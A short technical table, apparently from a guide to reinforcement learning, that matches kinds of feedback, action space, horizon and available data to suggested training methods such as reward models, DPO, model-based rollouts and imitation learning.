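| Human taste | Discrete text | One answer | Preferences between outputs | A reward model that scores the policy's own new outputs; DPO if sampling is too expensive |
| Expensive, from a physical machine | Continuous | Long | Some trials, with more possible | A dynamics model with short rollouts and a cautious critic |
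| Expensive or hard to reset, such as live websites | Discrete | Several steps | Recorded sessions | Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator, then a short period in the real environment |
| Very slow, such as experiments | Either | One proposal | Past results | Rank proposals with a model, test the best ones and retrain it |
| Unavailable during training | Either | Any | Fixed records only | Imitation, or cautious improvement close to the recorded behavior |
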